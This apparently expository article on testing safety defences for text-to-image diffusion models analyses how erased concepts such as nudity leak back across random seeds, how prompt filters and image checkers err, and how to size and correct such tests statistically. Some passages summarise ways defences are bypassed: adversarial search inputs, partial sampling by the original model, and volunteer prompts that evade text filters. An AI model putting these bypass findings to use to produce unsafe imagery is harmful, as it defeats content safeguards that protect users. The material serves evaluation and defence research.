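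They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten kinds of object and three art styles. Besides UCE and the two versions of ESD, the list includes:

- gradient ascent, which trains the model to become worse at pictures of the concept
- Task Vector, which first trains the model to produce the concept more readily and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction
- STEREO, which trains against prompts that bring the concept back
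- RECE, which repeats a closed-form edit several times.

The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept. The last column instead shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts that the model should still be able to draw.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Original model runs first 5 steps | Original model runs first 10 steps | Extra noise during sampling | Unrelated concepts |
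|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to work on an ordinary prompt, but they differ when the original model starts the picture. UCE and both versions of ESD then often complete the concept, which fits avoidance, while gradient ascent and Task Vector rarely do, which fits removal. Inputs found by deliberate search also recovered the concept more often from UCE and ESD than from gradient ascent, Task Vector or STEREO.

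Some methods are harder to assign to either category. STEREO resisted almost every test, but the concept returned in 21.2% of pictures once the original model ran ten steps. RECE did well in one of the tests that used inputs found by search, but completed the concept nearly as often as ESD-x. Task Vector could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night* when given the painting with part masked out. On the same masking test, the areas filled in by ESD-u resembled the concept slightly less than those filled in by gradient ascent, the reverse of what the two categories predict.

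Lu and colleagues also tracked what each model drew in place of the concept as the erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images moved steadily away from the original concept and often settled on one consistent replacement. With the two versions of ESD, this movement levelled off and the images were more varied, similar to what the model draws without a prompt. Lu and colleagues treat these results only as supporting evidence, because a method that avoids a concept can also produce a consistent replacement.

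The results for extra noise are the most relevant to seeds because they involve no special prompt. With fresh noise at every step, the concept came back in 27.7% of cases for ESD-u, up from 1.0%. But Lu and colleagues ran this test several times and kept the picture closest to the concept. Repeated runs alone make at least one leak more likely, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. A fairer baseline would be the best of an equal number of ordinary runs.

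Avoidance may explain why defences leak on ordinary seeds. If the model can still draw the concept, the defence depends on steering every run away from it, and some noise may start a run too close to the concept for the steering to work. This fits with the explanation from training, because too few useful updates could leave the steering weak for some noise. The avoidance explanation also applies to UCE.

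However, the category alone doesn't predict how often a method leaks. UCE and ESD are both avoidance methods, but UCE leaked more than twice as often as ESD in the 20-seed test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO were not in that test, so nobody can yet compare the two groups on equal terms. Removal also does more harm to unrelated concepts. The three methods that resisted best kept only 52% to 60% accuracy on them, compared with at least 70% for the other four.

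### Existence and frequency

A model can leak on starting noise that random sampling would almost never draw. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) tested models edited with nine erasure methods and found that, for every method, some plausible-looking noise still produced the erased concept. They suggest that fully erasing a concept may be intractable.

For users who draw seeds at random, the important question is how often such noise comes up, and knowing that it exists does very little to answer that. FMN and SalUn were both among the nine methods, but in the 20-seed test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, FMN leaked on 81% of images and SalUn on 2%.

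"Plausible-looking" has a technical meaning here. Rusanovsky and colleagues judge noise by its likelihood under the Gaussian distribution. For an array $x$ with $d$ entries, the logarithm of the density is

$$\log \mathcal{N}(x;0,I)=-\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi)-\frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$$

so the likelihood depends only on the norm $\|x\|$, the array's overall length. The squared norm is the sum of 16,384 squared entries, each of which averages 1, so the norm is close to $\sqrt{16{,}384}=128$. Its standard deviation is only about 0.7, and 99.7% of random arrays have a norm between roughly 126 and 130.

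An array with a norm of 128 therefore passes this check whatever picture it leads to. An array that leads to an unsafe picture can look as plausible as any other, whether such arrays are rare or common.

Suppose a prompt leaks whenever a weighted sum of the noise entries, scaled to have a standard normal distribution, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau=1.14$, about 12.7% of seeds leak, which is close to ESD's rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4. With $\tau=5$, about one seed in 3.5 million leaks. Yet a typical noise array just past the threshold has a norm of about 128.0 in the first case and 128.1 in the second, so one can't tell from the norm whether a prompt leaks often or almost never.

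Rusanovsky and colleagues also measure plausibility in relative terms, by comparing the noise for pictures of the erased concept with the noise for harmless photographs. In the example they plot, the likelihoods of both groups differ from those of ordinary random noise. If the noise for the erased concept is about as likely as the noise for the photographs, the model treats the concept much like other subjects, which is a reason to doubt that the knowledge has gone. The comparison doesn't estimate $p$, which requires drawing seeds at random and counting the leaks.

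### Are few-step models more sensitive to the seed?

Few-step models raise a further possibility, that the network itself responds more strongly to small differences in its input. Ziv and Sharif measured this on 500 real photographs mixed with noise. They changed each array $z$ slightly in several random directions $\delta_i$ and recorded the largest change in the predicted velocity $v$ relative to the change in the input:

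$$\max_i\frac{\|v(z+\delta_i)-v(z)\|}{\|\delta_i\|}$$

By this measure, FLUX Schnell was about 4.8 times as sensitive as FLUX Dev, and SD3.5 Turbo was 1.8 times as sensitive as SD3.5 Large. FLUX SCFM, which was trained with a lighter method, was about as sensitive as its teacher, FLUX Dev. The few-step models were especially sensitive near the start of sampling, when the layout forms, so one would expect their leaks to depend more on the seed.

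The five-seed results don't support the idea that leaks depend more on the seed in sensitive models. That dependence would make outcomes for the same prompt less alike, which would lower the within-prompt correlation. The table compares the sensitivity ratios with the correlations that a beta distribution gives for the models without a defence.

| Few-step model | Full-step model for comparison | Sensitivity ratio | Correlation, full-step | Correlation, few-step |
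|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | FLUX Dev | 4.78 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| FLUX SCFM | FLUX Dev | 1.01 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| SD3.5 Turbo | SD3.5 Large | 1.81 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Schnell is nearly five times as sensitive as Dev but has the same correlation. Turbo's correlation is higher than its teacher's, so its leaks seem to depend less on the seed. With ESD, the correlation is about 0.31 on Schnell and 0.11 on Dev, again the opposite of what one would expect from the sensitivity ratio.

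The measurement was a poor guide to the effect of changing the seed. It used an empty prompt and changed the input by at most about 1% of its size, whereas two seeds give unrelated arrays. It also covered only one prediction by the network, but a finished picture depends on a series of them.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Restoring Initial Noise Sensitivity in Text-to-Image Distillation via Geometric Alignment* that few-step training makes models less sensitive to initial noise. They attribute this to training that matches the student's outputs to the teacher's point by point, which flattens the relation between input and output. This finding can be true even if a network reacts sharply to tiny changes in its input, because it can still produce similar pictures from very different noise.

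Ziv and Sharif made the measurements to find out why erasure works less well on few-step models, and they describe the results as a diagnosis, not a full causal account. Sensitivity can't fully explain even the weaker erasure on few-step models. FLUX SCFM is no more sensitive than its teacher, FLUX Dev, but with EraseAnything it leaks on 16.3% of images, twice the teacher's rate.

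## How filter and detector errors add up over seeds

Prompt filters and image checkers leave the image generator unchanged, so their behaviour across seeds is easier to work out than that of an erased model. Both are classifiers that make errors. A prompt filter repeats the same error on every seed, while an image checker can make a new one on each image. The detectors used in safety tests also make errors, which add up as the number of seeds grows.

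### Prompt filters

A deterministic prompt filter gives one verdict per prompt. If $v_i$ is 1 when the filter admits prompt $i$ and 0 when it blocks it, the expected any-of-$k$ rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\,\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

The filter keeps blocked prompts out of this sum for every seed, but it doesn't change how often admitted prompts leak. It therefore lowers the level at which the growth curve flattens without slowing the growth for the prompts it admits. Its false alarms also hold for every seed, so a user whose harmless prompt is blocked can't get a picture by trying again.

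Prompt filters can miss many unsafe prompts. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition in which volunteers submitted harmful images and the prompts that produced them. Five trained raters judged each prompt and image. A set of text classifiers missed about 69% of the prompts that the raters considered unsafe, and the raters considered 87% of the images from those missed prompts unsafe too. Both figures are probably much higher than they would be for ordinary users, because the volunteers were looking for failures.

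### Image checkers

An image checker delivers a leak only if the generator makes an unsafe picture and the checker then misses it. For one prompt,

$$P(\text{delivered leak})=P(\text{unsafe})\times P(\text{missed}\mid\text{unsafe})$$

If a prompt gives an unsafe picture on 20% of seeds and the checker misses 10% of those pictures, 2% of requests return an unsafe picture. A user who makes 20 requests has a chance of $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33%, of seeing at least one, compared with about 99% without the checker.

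Users who get a black image often try again, so the share of delivered pictures that leak also matters. In this example, the checker withholds 18% of all pictures, so 2.4% of the delivered ones leak. A user who keeps trying until 20 pictures are delivered has a 39% chance of seeing at least one leak.

These figures assume that the checker misses each unsafe picture independently. In practice, misses on the same prompt tend to occur together, because the prompt determines much of what causes them. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 hand-labelled images, including both photographs and AI-generated pictures. The AI-generated images that classifiers wrongly passed as safe included many nudes in an artistic style and grids of smaller pictures. A prompt that asks for an oil painting will usually produce one on every seed, so a checker that misses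 the first unsafe painting is likely to miss the next.

### Both filters in series

Suppose a service uses both a prompt filter and an image checker. Out of 1,000 prompts, 100 produce unsafe pictures on half of all seeds, and the other 900 never do. The prompt filter blocks 60 of the 100, and the image checker misses 10% of the unsafe pictures that remain.

| Filters | Leaks per requested image | Prompts that leak within 20 seeds |
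|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 100 |
| Prompt filter only | 2% | 40 |
| Both, with independent misses | 0.2% | about 26 |
| Both, with all misses on four prompts | 0.2% | 4 |

If the checker's misses are independent, each of the 40 admitted prompts leaks on 5% of seeds, and about 26 leak at least once in 20 seeds. In the last row, the checker misses every unsafe picture from four prompts and catches every one from the other 36. The image-level leak rate is the same, but all the leaks come from those four prompts, which each leak on half their seeds. A test with five seeds per prompt would probably find all four, and the developer could add them to the prompt filter.

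The example also assumes that the checker works equally well on prompts that got past the prompt filter, which could be wrong if the same prompts defeat both. The data from Quaye and colleagues allow a rough check. Image classifiers flagged about 5 percentage points fewer images than human raters did for prompts that passed the text classifiers, and about 10 points fewer for prompts that the text classifiers caught. So the image classifiers don't seem to have done worse on the prompts that got through, although false alarms offset some of the misses in these figures.

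### False alarms in a safety test

A detector's sensitivity is the share of unsafe images it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe images it passes. A specificity of 99% means a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Suppose a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate tests a defence that never leaks. The measured image-level leak rate is only 1%, but the measured any-of-20 rate is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, and would be 63% with 100 seeds. Every prompt would appear to have a small chance of leaking.

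A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model built to judge image safety, flagged about 1% of the pictures generated from harmless prompts, whatever the training data. They attribute this to classifier noise.

They also ran 256 prompts on 16 seeds each, using a model trained only on images that LlavaGuard had passed. Most of the prompts came from a set meant to provoke unsafe images. LlavaGuard flagged no images for 57% of the prompts, some for 40% and all for 2%, so about 43% of prompts had at least one flagged image. If LlavaGuard wrongly flags 1% of safe images, independently of one another, about 15% of prompts that produce only safe images would still get at least one flag in 16 seeds. The true share of prompts that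 produce at least one unsafe image in 16 seeds would then be closer to 33%.

False alarms can also cluster on particular prompts. If a detector always flags the same 1% of harmless prompts, a safe defence scores 1% for any number of seeds. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the inflation at 20 seeds can therefore range from 1 to 18 points. Testers can measure this inflation by running harmless prompts with the same number of seeds and counting how many get at least one flag. The prompts should resemble those in the real test, since a detector that never flags a landscape may still flag swimwear.

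Missed leaks lower the measured leak rate, but extra seeds often make up for them. If a prompt leaks on 10 of 20 seeds, a detector with 70% sensitivity would lower the measured leak rate for that prompt from 50% to 35%, but it would almost certainly flag at least one image. For an any-of-20 rate, a low false-alarm rate therefore often matters more than high sensitivity. The exceptions are prompts that leak on only one or two seeds, and prompts whose leaks the detector always misses.

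### Correcting the leak rate

If testers know the sensitivity $Se$ and the specificity $Sp$, they can correct the image-level leak rate. The measured rate consists of the leaks that the detector catches and the safe images that it wrongly flags:

$$R_{\text{measured}}=Se\cdot R+(1-Sp)(1-R)$$

Solving for the true rate $R$ gives

$$R=\frac{R_{\text{measured}}+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

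NudeNet flagged 8.2% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with ESD. If its sensitivity were 70% and its specificity 99%, the true rate would be $(0.082-0.01)/0.69$, or about 10.4%. If the specificity were 95% and the sensitivity unchanged, the true rate would be about 4.9%. These accuracy figures are hypothetical, but they show that a small error in the specificity can halve the estimated rate when leaks are rare.

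The same formula doesn't work for an any-of-$k$ rate. The perfectly safe defence in the earlier example scored 18% on any-of-20. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, the formula would "correct" this to 25%, when the true value is zero.

The formula fails because $Se$ and $Sp$ describe single images, while the any-of-$k$ rate counts prompts. A specificity of 99% per image falls to about 82% for a whole prompt with 20 seeds. The sensitivity for a whole prompt depends on how many of its images are unsafe, so no single pair of values works for every prompt. A prompt with ten unsafe images is almost certain to be flagged, but a prompt with one could easily be missed.

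A correction is possible if the detector's errors are independent from image to image. With $b_{i,j}$ again 1 for a flagged image and 0 otherwise, the quantity

$$\frac{Se-b_{i,j}}{Se+Sp-1}$$

equals 1 on average for a safe image and 0 on average for an unsafe one. Multiplying it over the $k$ images of a prompt, and then averaging over prompts, gives an unbiased estimate of the share of prompts that stay safe. With 20 images and the same made-up accuracy, a prompt with no flags counts as 1.33 and a prompt with one flag counts as −0.57. These odd values balance out over many prompts, but only if the errors really are independent. If the detector keeps making the same mistake on the same prompt, the correction fails.

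### Two detectors on the same images

The choice of detector can matter more than the choice of defence. Ziv and Sharif ran both NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion safety checker on the images in their nudity test:

| Model | Defence | NudeNet, per image | Safety checker, per image | Safety checker, any-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | None | 24.3% | 54.2% | 81.5% |
| SD3.5 Large | ESD | 8.2% | 38.9% | 71.9% |
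| SD3.5 Turbo | None | 32.3% | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| SD3.5 Turbo | ESD | 15.0% | 56.9% | 82.1% |
| FLUX Dev | None | 25.6% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| FLUX Dev | ESD | 5.7% | 32.5% | 62.6% |
| FLUX Schnell | None | 23.5% | 56.2% | 80.2% |
| FLUX Schnell | ESD | 17.9% | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| FLUX Schnell | EraseAnything | 16.1% | 52.6% | 81.2% |

On SD3.5 Large, ESD removes 66% of the unsafe images according to NudeNet, but only 28% according to the safety checker. With ESD on and five seeds per prompt, the safety checker still flags 71.9% of prompts, compared with 26.5% for NudeNet. By the checker's labels, ESD changed only about one prompt in ten from unsafe to safe across all five seeds.

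Ziv and Sharif describe the two detectors as "mutually consistent", which is mostly true of the direction of their results. With both detectors, few-step models leak more than their teachers, and every erasure method tested lowers the leak rate per image. The safety checker's underlying scores are consistent with this. SD3.5 Turbo generated 77% of the SD3.5 images that scored above 0.25 for similarity to an unsafe concept, and SD3.5 Large generated the rest.

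The detectors disagree on individual images. Their totals for SD3.5 Large with ESD differ by 31% of the images, so they must disagree on at least that many. They also rank ESD and EraseAnything in opposite orders on FLUX Schnell. When Ziv and Sharif ran full-step models with fewer steps, NudeNet's any-of-5 rate rose in all four comparisons, while the safety checker's fell slightly in two.

The two detectors look for different things, which probably explains part of the gap. NudeNet has to detect an exposed body part, while the safety checker compares the whole picture with a set of sexual concepts, so it can flag a suggestive picture of a clothed person. Ziv and Sharif didn't have people label the images, so it isn't clear which detector is closer to human judgment.

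### How accurate are the detectors?

The results in *UnsafeBench* are less reassuring than Ziv and Sharif suggest when they cite it as evidence that both detectors agree with human annotators. Qu and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed unsafe images and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On AI-generated images in the sexual category, NudeNet scored 0.596 and the safety checker 0.727. For every 100 correctly flagged unsafe images, NudeNet made about 136 mistakes and the safety checker about 75. Both did better on real photographs, scoring 0.650 and 0.833.

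F1 scores can't go into the correction formula, because many combinations of sensitivity and specificity give the same score. Quaye and colleagues give the two figures separately for a set of seven image classifiers, which flagged an image if any one of them did. Judged against the majority vote of five human raters, the set missed 14% of the harmful images and flagged 13% of the safe ones.

These error rates don't apply to other tests. Correcting a measured leak rate of 8.2% for a 13% false-alarm rate would give a negative number. The volunteers picked every image in the competition because it looked harmful to them, so even the "safe" ones were borderline.

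A detector's accuracy can also change with the defence. In the human check on Stable Diffusion 1.4 described earlier, annotators found only slightly more nudity than Open-NSFW2 did in the original model's images, but nearly twice as much in ESD's. If the two sets of prompts were comparable, the detector missed few of the original model's unsafe images but almost half of ESD's, possibly because the nudity that survives erasure is less explicit or more distorted. A tester who measured the detector's sensitivity on the original model and applied it to ESD would then greatly underestimate ESD's leak rate.

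### Vision-language models as judges

Newer detectors often use vision-language models, which can follow a written definition of what is unsafe. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, two general-purpose models did better on AI-generated sexual images than NudeNet or the safety checker. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 0.827 and the open model LLaVA scored 0.866.

GPT-4V's performance depends on its instructions, however. Its overall F1 score was 0.61 when it was told only to classify an image as safe or unsafe, and 0.68 to 0.71 when the instructions included definitions. Qu and colleagues therefore asked each model three times with different wording and took the majority verdict. They estimate that GPT-4V costs about $20 and takes about 50 minutes per 1,000 images. At that rate, a test with 200 prompts and 20 seeds would cost about $80 and take over three hours. Using all three wordings would triple both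 figures.

Newer judges still disagree with each other. Friedrich and colleagues compared the safety checker with three vision-language judges on the 10,000 outputs of one model, on the images from which they had drawn their training data, and on a separate set of web photographs:

| Judge | Generated images flagged | Training images flagged | Web photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 16.6% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
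| ShieldGemma 2 | 19.3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 9.2% | 12.8% | 3.4% |
| Safety checker | 9.2% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

According to all four judges, models trained on more unsafe images produced more unsafe images, at least when comparing the main models with the largest training sets. But ShieldGemma 2 flagged twice as many generated images as LlamaGuard 3, while LlamaGuard 3 flagged more than seven times as many training images as ShieldGemma 2. Neither judge is therefore consistently stricter, and a conversion factor between their counts calculated on one set of images could be badly wrong on another. The comparison measures only how far the judges agree, since nobody checked their classifications against human labels.

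### Using several detectors

One remedy is to use more than one detector, but the result depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose two detectors each have a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. If a flag from either one counts as a leak, the sensitivity rises to 91%, but a perfectly safe defence scores 33% on any-of-20. If both must flag the image, that score falls to 0.2%, but the sensitivity drops to 49%.

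Combining real detectors helps less because their errors overlap. Q16 and the safety checker, for example, both rely on CLIP. Qu and colleagues tested the common rule that counts an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. Over the categories the pair covers, the rule's F1 score was 0.665, or about one mistake for every correct flag.

*SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) instead averaged the rates from four detectors: Q16, NudeNet, the safety checker and a multi-headed classifier called MHSC. On the I2P prompts, the average was 25% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 10% with SLD at its strongest setting. Schramowski and colleagues had reported 39% and 9% with the either-detector rule. An average depends less on the faults of any one detector, but it does not classify individual images and can hide large disagreements between detectors. Reporting each detector's rate separately, at one seed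 and at $k$ seeds, is more informative.

### Adding human review

Human reviewers can correct the measured leak rate by checking all the flagged images and a random sample of those the detector passed. Suppose a detector flags 500 of 4,000 images, and reviewers confirm that 400 of them are leaks. They then check 350 of the 3,500 passed images and find 14 leaks, which suggests about 140 among all 3,500. The estimated leak rate is $(400 + 140)/4{,}000$, or 13.5%, and the reviewers have checked only 850 images.

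Reviewing only the flagged images would remove the false alarms but leave every missed leak uncounted. This matters most for a defence such as ESD, where the detector may miss half of the leaks.

To estimate an any-of-$k$ rate, the reviewers should sample whole prompts. They can first check each prompt's flagged images, stopping at the first confirmed leak. They then randomly sample the prompts with no confirmed leak and check every image from those. Suppose 60 of 200 prompts have a confirmed leak, and 7 of 35 sampled from the other 140 also leak. That suggests 28 more leaking prompts among the 140, for an any-of-20 rate of 44%. With only 35 sampled prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. This method also works when the detector's errors cluster by prompt, because it doesn't assume they are independent.

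Human labels also contain errors. Qu and colleagues report 78% agreement between their annotators, so a test needs a written definition of a leak and more than one reviewer for doubtful images. Reviewers also must view disturbing material, which is one reason Ziv and Sharif give for relying on automated detectors. Qu and colleagues did the labelling themselves, with limits on exposure, scheduled breaks and regular mental health checks.

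## How many seeds and prompts a test needs

Even with a perfect detector, a test covers only a few of the seeds and prompts that users will try. A tester who wants to show that one particular prompt doesn't leak needs many seeds. To estimate an average leak rate, adding prompts usually helps more than adding seeds.

### Clearing a single prompt

Suppose a prompt produces no leaks on $K$ random seeds. If its leak probability is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^K$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is

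$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/K}$$

which is the exact 95% upper confidence bound. After 20 clean seeds the bound is 13.9%, so a clean 20-seed test is weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

Turning the formula around gives the number of clean seeds needed for a chosen bound:

$$K\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Bounding $p$ below 1% takes 299 clean seeds, and bounding it below 0.1% takes 2,995. The rule of three approximates the bound as $3/K$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. This gives 15% for 20 seeds, which is slightly too high, and 1.0% for 299.

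If the prompt leaks on $c$ of the $K$ seeds, the upper bound is the $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{c}\binom{K}{j}p^j(1-p)^{K-j}=0.05$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $c$ leaks or fewer. One leak in 20 seeds gives an estimate of 5% and an upper bound of 21.6%.

The 95% confidence applies to one prompt at a time. If 200 prompts each leaked on 13.9% of seeds, about ten of them would still produce no leaks in 20 seeds, and a tester would be wrong to call those ten safer than the rest. To make a statement about all 200 at once, the tester can divide the 5% error rate by 200 (the Bonferroni correction). With that correction, 20 seeds without a leak show only that a prompt's leak rate is below 34%. Showing that every prompt's leak rate is below 1% takes 826 leak-free seeds per prompt, or 165,200 images in total, so clearing prompts individually is practical only for a short list.

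### Estimating the average leak rate

For an average over many prompts, the tester can pool the images, but images from the same prompt tend to have similar outcomes. With $N$ randomly chosen prompts and $K$ independent seeds for each, the variance of the image-level leak rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_{\text{image}})=\frac{m(1-m)}{NK}\,\big[1+(K-1)\rho\big]$$

where $m$ is the mean leak probability and $\rho$ the within-prompt correlation. The fraction is the variance for $NK$ unrelated images. The bracket is the design effect, a term from survey research, where interviewing several people in one household causes the same problem. If $\rho$ is 0, the design effect is 1 and every image counts in full. If $\rho$ is 1, it equals $K$, and all seeds after the first add nothing.

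The re-emergence rate of ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 implies a correlation of about 0.45 between images from the same prompt. With 20 seeds per prompt, the design effect is $1+19\times0.45=9.55$. The 4,000 images in the test by Komaei Koma and colleagues therefore estimate the average about as precisely as 420 independent images would.

The table shows other designs for a defence with the same correlation and ESD's leak rate of 12.75%.

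| Prompts × seeds | Images | Equivalent independent images | 95% margin on the leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 200 | ±4.6 points |
| 200 × 5 | 1,000 | 357 | ±3.5 points |
| 200 × 20 | 4,000 | 419 | ±3.2 points |
| 200 × 100 | 20,000 | 439 | ±3.1 points |
| 800 × 5 | 4,000 | 1,429 | ±1.7 points |
| 4,000 × 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | ±1.0 points |

With 200 prompts, going from 20 seeds to 100 requires 16,000 more images and hardly changes the margin of error. Adding seeds can't make the test more precise than one with $N/\rho$, or about 444, independent images. Spreading the 20-seed test's 4,000 images over 4,000 prompts instead cuts its margin to a third.

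If new prompts cost nothing, one seed per prompt therefore gives the most precise average. But writing and checking prompts takes time. If each new prompt costs as much as $r$ images, the best number of seeds per prompt is about

$$K=\sqrt{r\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With $r=20$ and $\rho=0.45$, this is about five. Ready-made sets such as I2P have thousands of prompts, so one or two seeds are enough. Two is better because one image per prompt gives no information about the correlation.

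Each prompt contributes a single yes or no to an any-of-20 rate with 20 seeds per prompt, so the margin of error depends on the number of prompts. If the rate is about 41%, the beta estimate for ESD, 200 prompts give a margin of ±6.8 percentage points.

When a test finds no leaks, the correlation between images from the same prompt can't be estimated, so only the worst-case bound on the leak rate is safe to claim. Suppose 200 random prompts are each run with 20 seeds and no image leaks. If all 4,000 images were independent, the 95% upper bound on the average leak rate would be 0.075%. In the worst case, each prompt either always or never leaks, so the test amounts to 200 observations and the bound is 1.5%.

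### Margins of error from a bootstrap

The variance formula covers only the image-level rate. For other metrics, the tester can use a bootstrap. With several seeds per prompt, it should resample whole prompts:

1. Draw $N$ prompts from the $N$ in the test, with replacement.
2. Keep all $K$ labels for every prompt drawn, counting a prompt twice if it comes up twice.
3. Compute the metric on this new set.
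4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Resampling individual images instead would treat them as independent, which would make the interval for ESD's 4,000 images only about a third as wide as it should be.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), which presents an add-on for guidance defences such as SLD, resamples by prompt. But its test has 1,000 prompts and 1,000 images per defence, apparently one image per prompt. If so, resampling by prompt is the same as resampling by image.

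Many papers instead report a plus-or-minus value over repeated runs, which can be much too small. Komaei Koma and colleagues give ESD's count over 20 seeds as 510 ± 10, where 10 is the standard deviation over ten runs, equal to a quarter of a percentage point. All ten runs used the same 200 prompts, so the ±10 doesn't include variation between prompts. With a correlation of 0.45, drawing new seeds for the same prompts should change the count by about 16 (one standard deviation), and drawing new prompts as well should change it by about 65.

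This matters for close comparisons. ACE's count is 491 ± 8, and averaging over ten runs makes its lead over ESD look reliable, but another 200 prompts from the same benchmark could easily reverse that lead.

It is also unclear what varied between the runs. The fixed-seed counts have margins too, such as 28 ± 2 for ESD, so something other than the image seeds must have changed, perhaps the training. The margin on UCE's fixed-seed count, 71 ± 4, is harder to explain because UCE's edit involves no random training.

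Friedrich and colleagues report an unsafe rate of 15.6%, with a margin of ±1.1 points, over 256 prompts with 16 seeds each. This margin treats all 4,096 images as independent. However, 57% of the prompts never gave an unsafe image. If the prompts' probabilities of giving an unsafe image follow a beta distribution, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between images from the same prompt, and the margin should be about ±3.2 points.

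### Training seeds and generation seeds

Defences that involve training have another source of randomness, the training seed. It controls choices such as the order of the training data, so training twice with the same recipe but different seeds can produce models that leak at different rates.

Friedrich and colleagues varied both the training seed and the generation seed. They trained five models, each with a different training seed, on data from which they had removed every image their classifier flagged. They trained another five in the same way on data with 1.2% unsafe images. Every model then made 10,000 images with each of five generation seeds, which gave 25 unsafe rates for each type of training data.

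| Training data | Lowest and highest rate | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance due to training seed | Variance due to generation seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% unsafe | 20.6% and 22.9% | 21.8% | 0.65 points | 6% | 50% |
| Filtered | 11.4% and 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.68 points | 55% | 23% |

With 1.2% unsafe images, any one of the 25 runs would have given a good estimate of the others. With filtered data, the result seemed to depend much more on the training seed, averaging 14.5% for one seed and 19.3% for another.

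However, the published grids seem to contain an error. For both types of data, the five rates for training seed 42 are identical, in the same order, to the five rates for generation seed 42. These should come from different models and images, apart from the one combination they share, so the most likely explanation is a copying mistake. Without both sets of rates, training seed 137 still stands out on the filtered data, averaging about 15%, compared with 18% to 19% for the other three training seeds.

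But this difference did not appear when Friedrich and colleagues retrained the filtered-data model on other hardware with training seeds 42 and 137. Each copy produced unsafe images for 15.6% of a 4,000-prompt sample. This casts doubt on the large share of variance attributed to the training seed.

Their main comparison is better supported. The published 95% intervals are 16.7% to 18.8% for filtered data and 21.5% to 22.1% for data with 1.2% unsafe images. These intervals assume that the 25 rates in each set are independent, although each set comes from only five trained models. Using the five models' averages instead widens the interval for filtered data to about 15% to 20%, still below the rates for the other models.

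A company that plans to release one trained model can test only that model. A researcher who claims that one erasure method beats another needs to train several copies with each method, using different training seeds, because the difference between two single copies could be due to chance.

### Stable totals and unstable prompts

The generation seed can determine whether a prompt gives an unsafe image even when the overall unsafe rate barely changes from one seed to the next. In the 16-seed test by Friedrich and colleagues, 40% of the prompts gave unsafe images on some seeds and not on others.

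ESD's results show how the total number of leaks can stay similar across seeds even though roughly half of the prompts that leak are different. With 200 prompts and a leak rate of 12.75%, about 25 prompts leak on any one seed. Given the correlation of 0.45, only about 13 of those leak again on a second seed. The other 12 or so come out safe, and about 12 prompts that had been safe now leak. These gains and losses nearly cancel, so the total typically changes by only about five.

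More generally, the expected share of prompts whose outcome differs between two seeds is

$$2m(1-m)(1-\rho)$$

or about 12% for ESD. The total becomes steadier as the number of prompts grows, but this share stays the same. A tester who wants to know whether individual outcomes are stable has to compare the two lists of failures, not the two totals.

### Using the same noise with and without the defence

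To measure how much a defence helps, a tester can run each prompt and seed twice, once with the defence off and once with it on. Each pair of images has four possible outcomes: both are safe, both are unsafe, only the undefended image is unsafe, or only the defended image is unsafe. The two leak rates alone don't show how often the last outcome occurs, because the difference between them gives only the net change.

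Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. If $A$ and $B$ are the two measured rates, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

When the same prompts and seeds tend to be difficult for both versions, the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference falls. *Decoupled Safety Control* compares two add-ons for SLD on the same 1,000 prompts meant to defeat defences, and reports a paired interval of about ±2.8 points. Treating the two sets of results as independent would have given about ±3.7 points. Without pairing, the same precision would have required nearly 1.8 times as many images.

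A bootstrap can preserve the pairing by resampling prompts and keeping each prompt's results from both versions together. Different prompts should still have different seeds. If every prompt used the same few noise arrays, a peculiarity of one array could affect the whole test, and adding prompts would not average it out.

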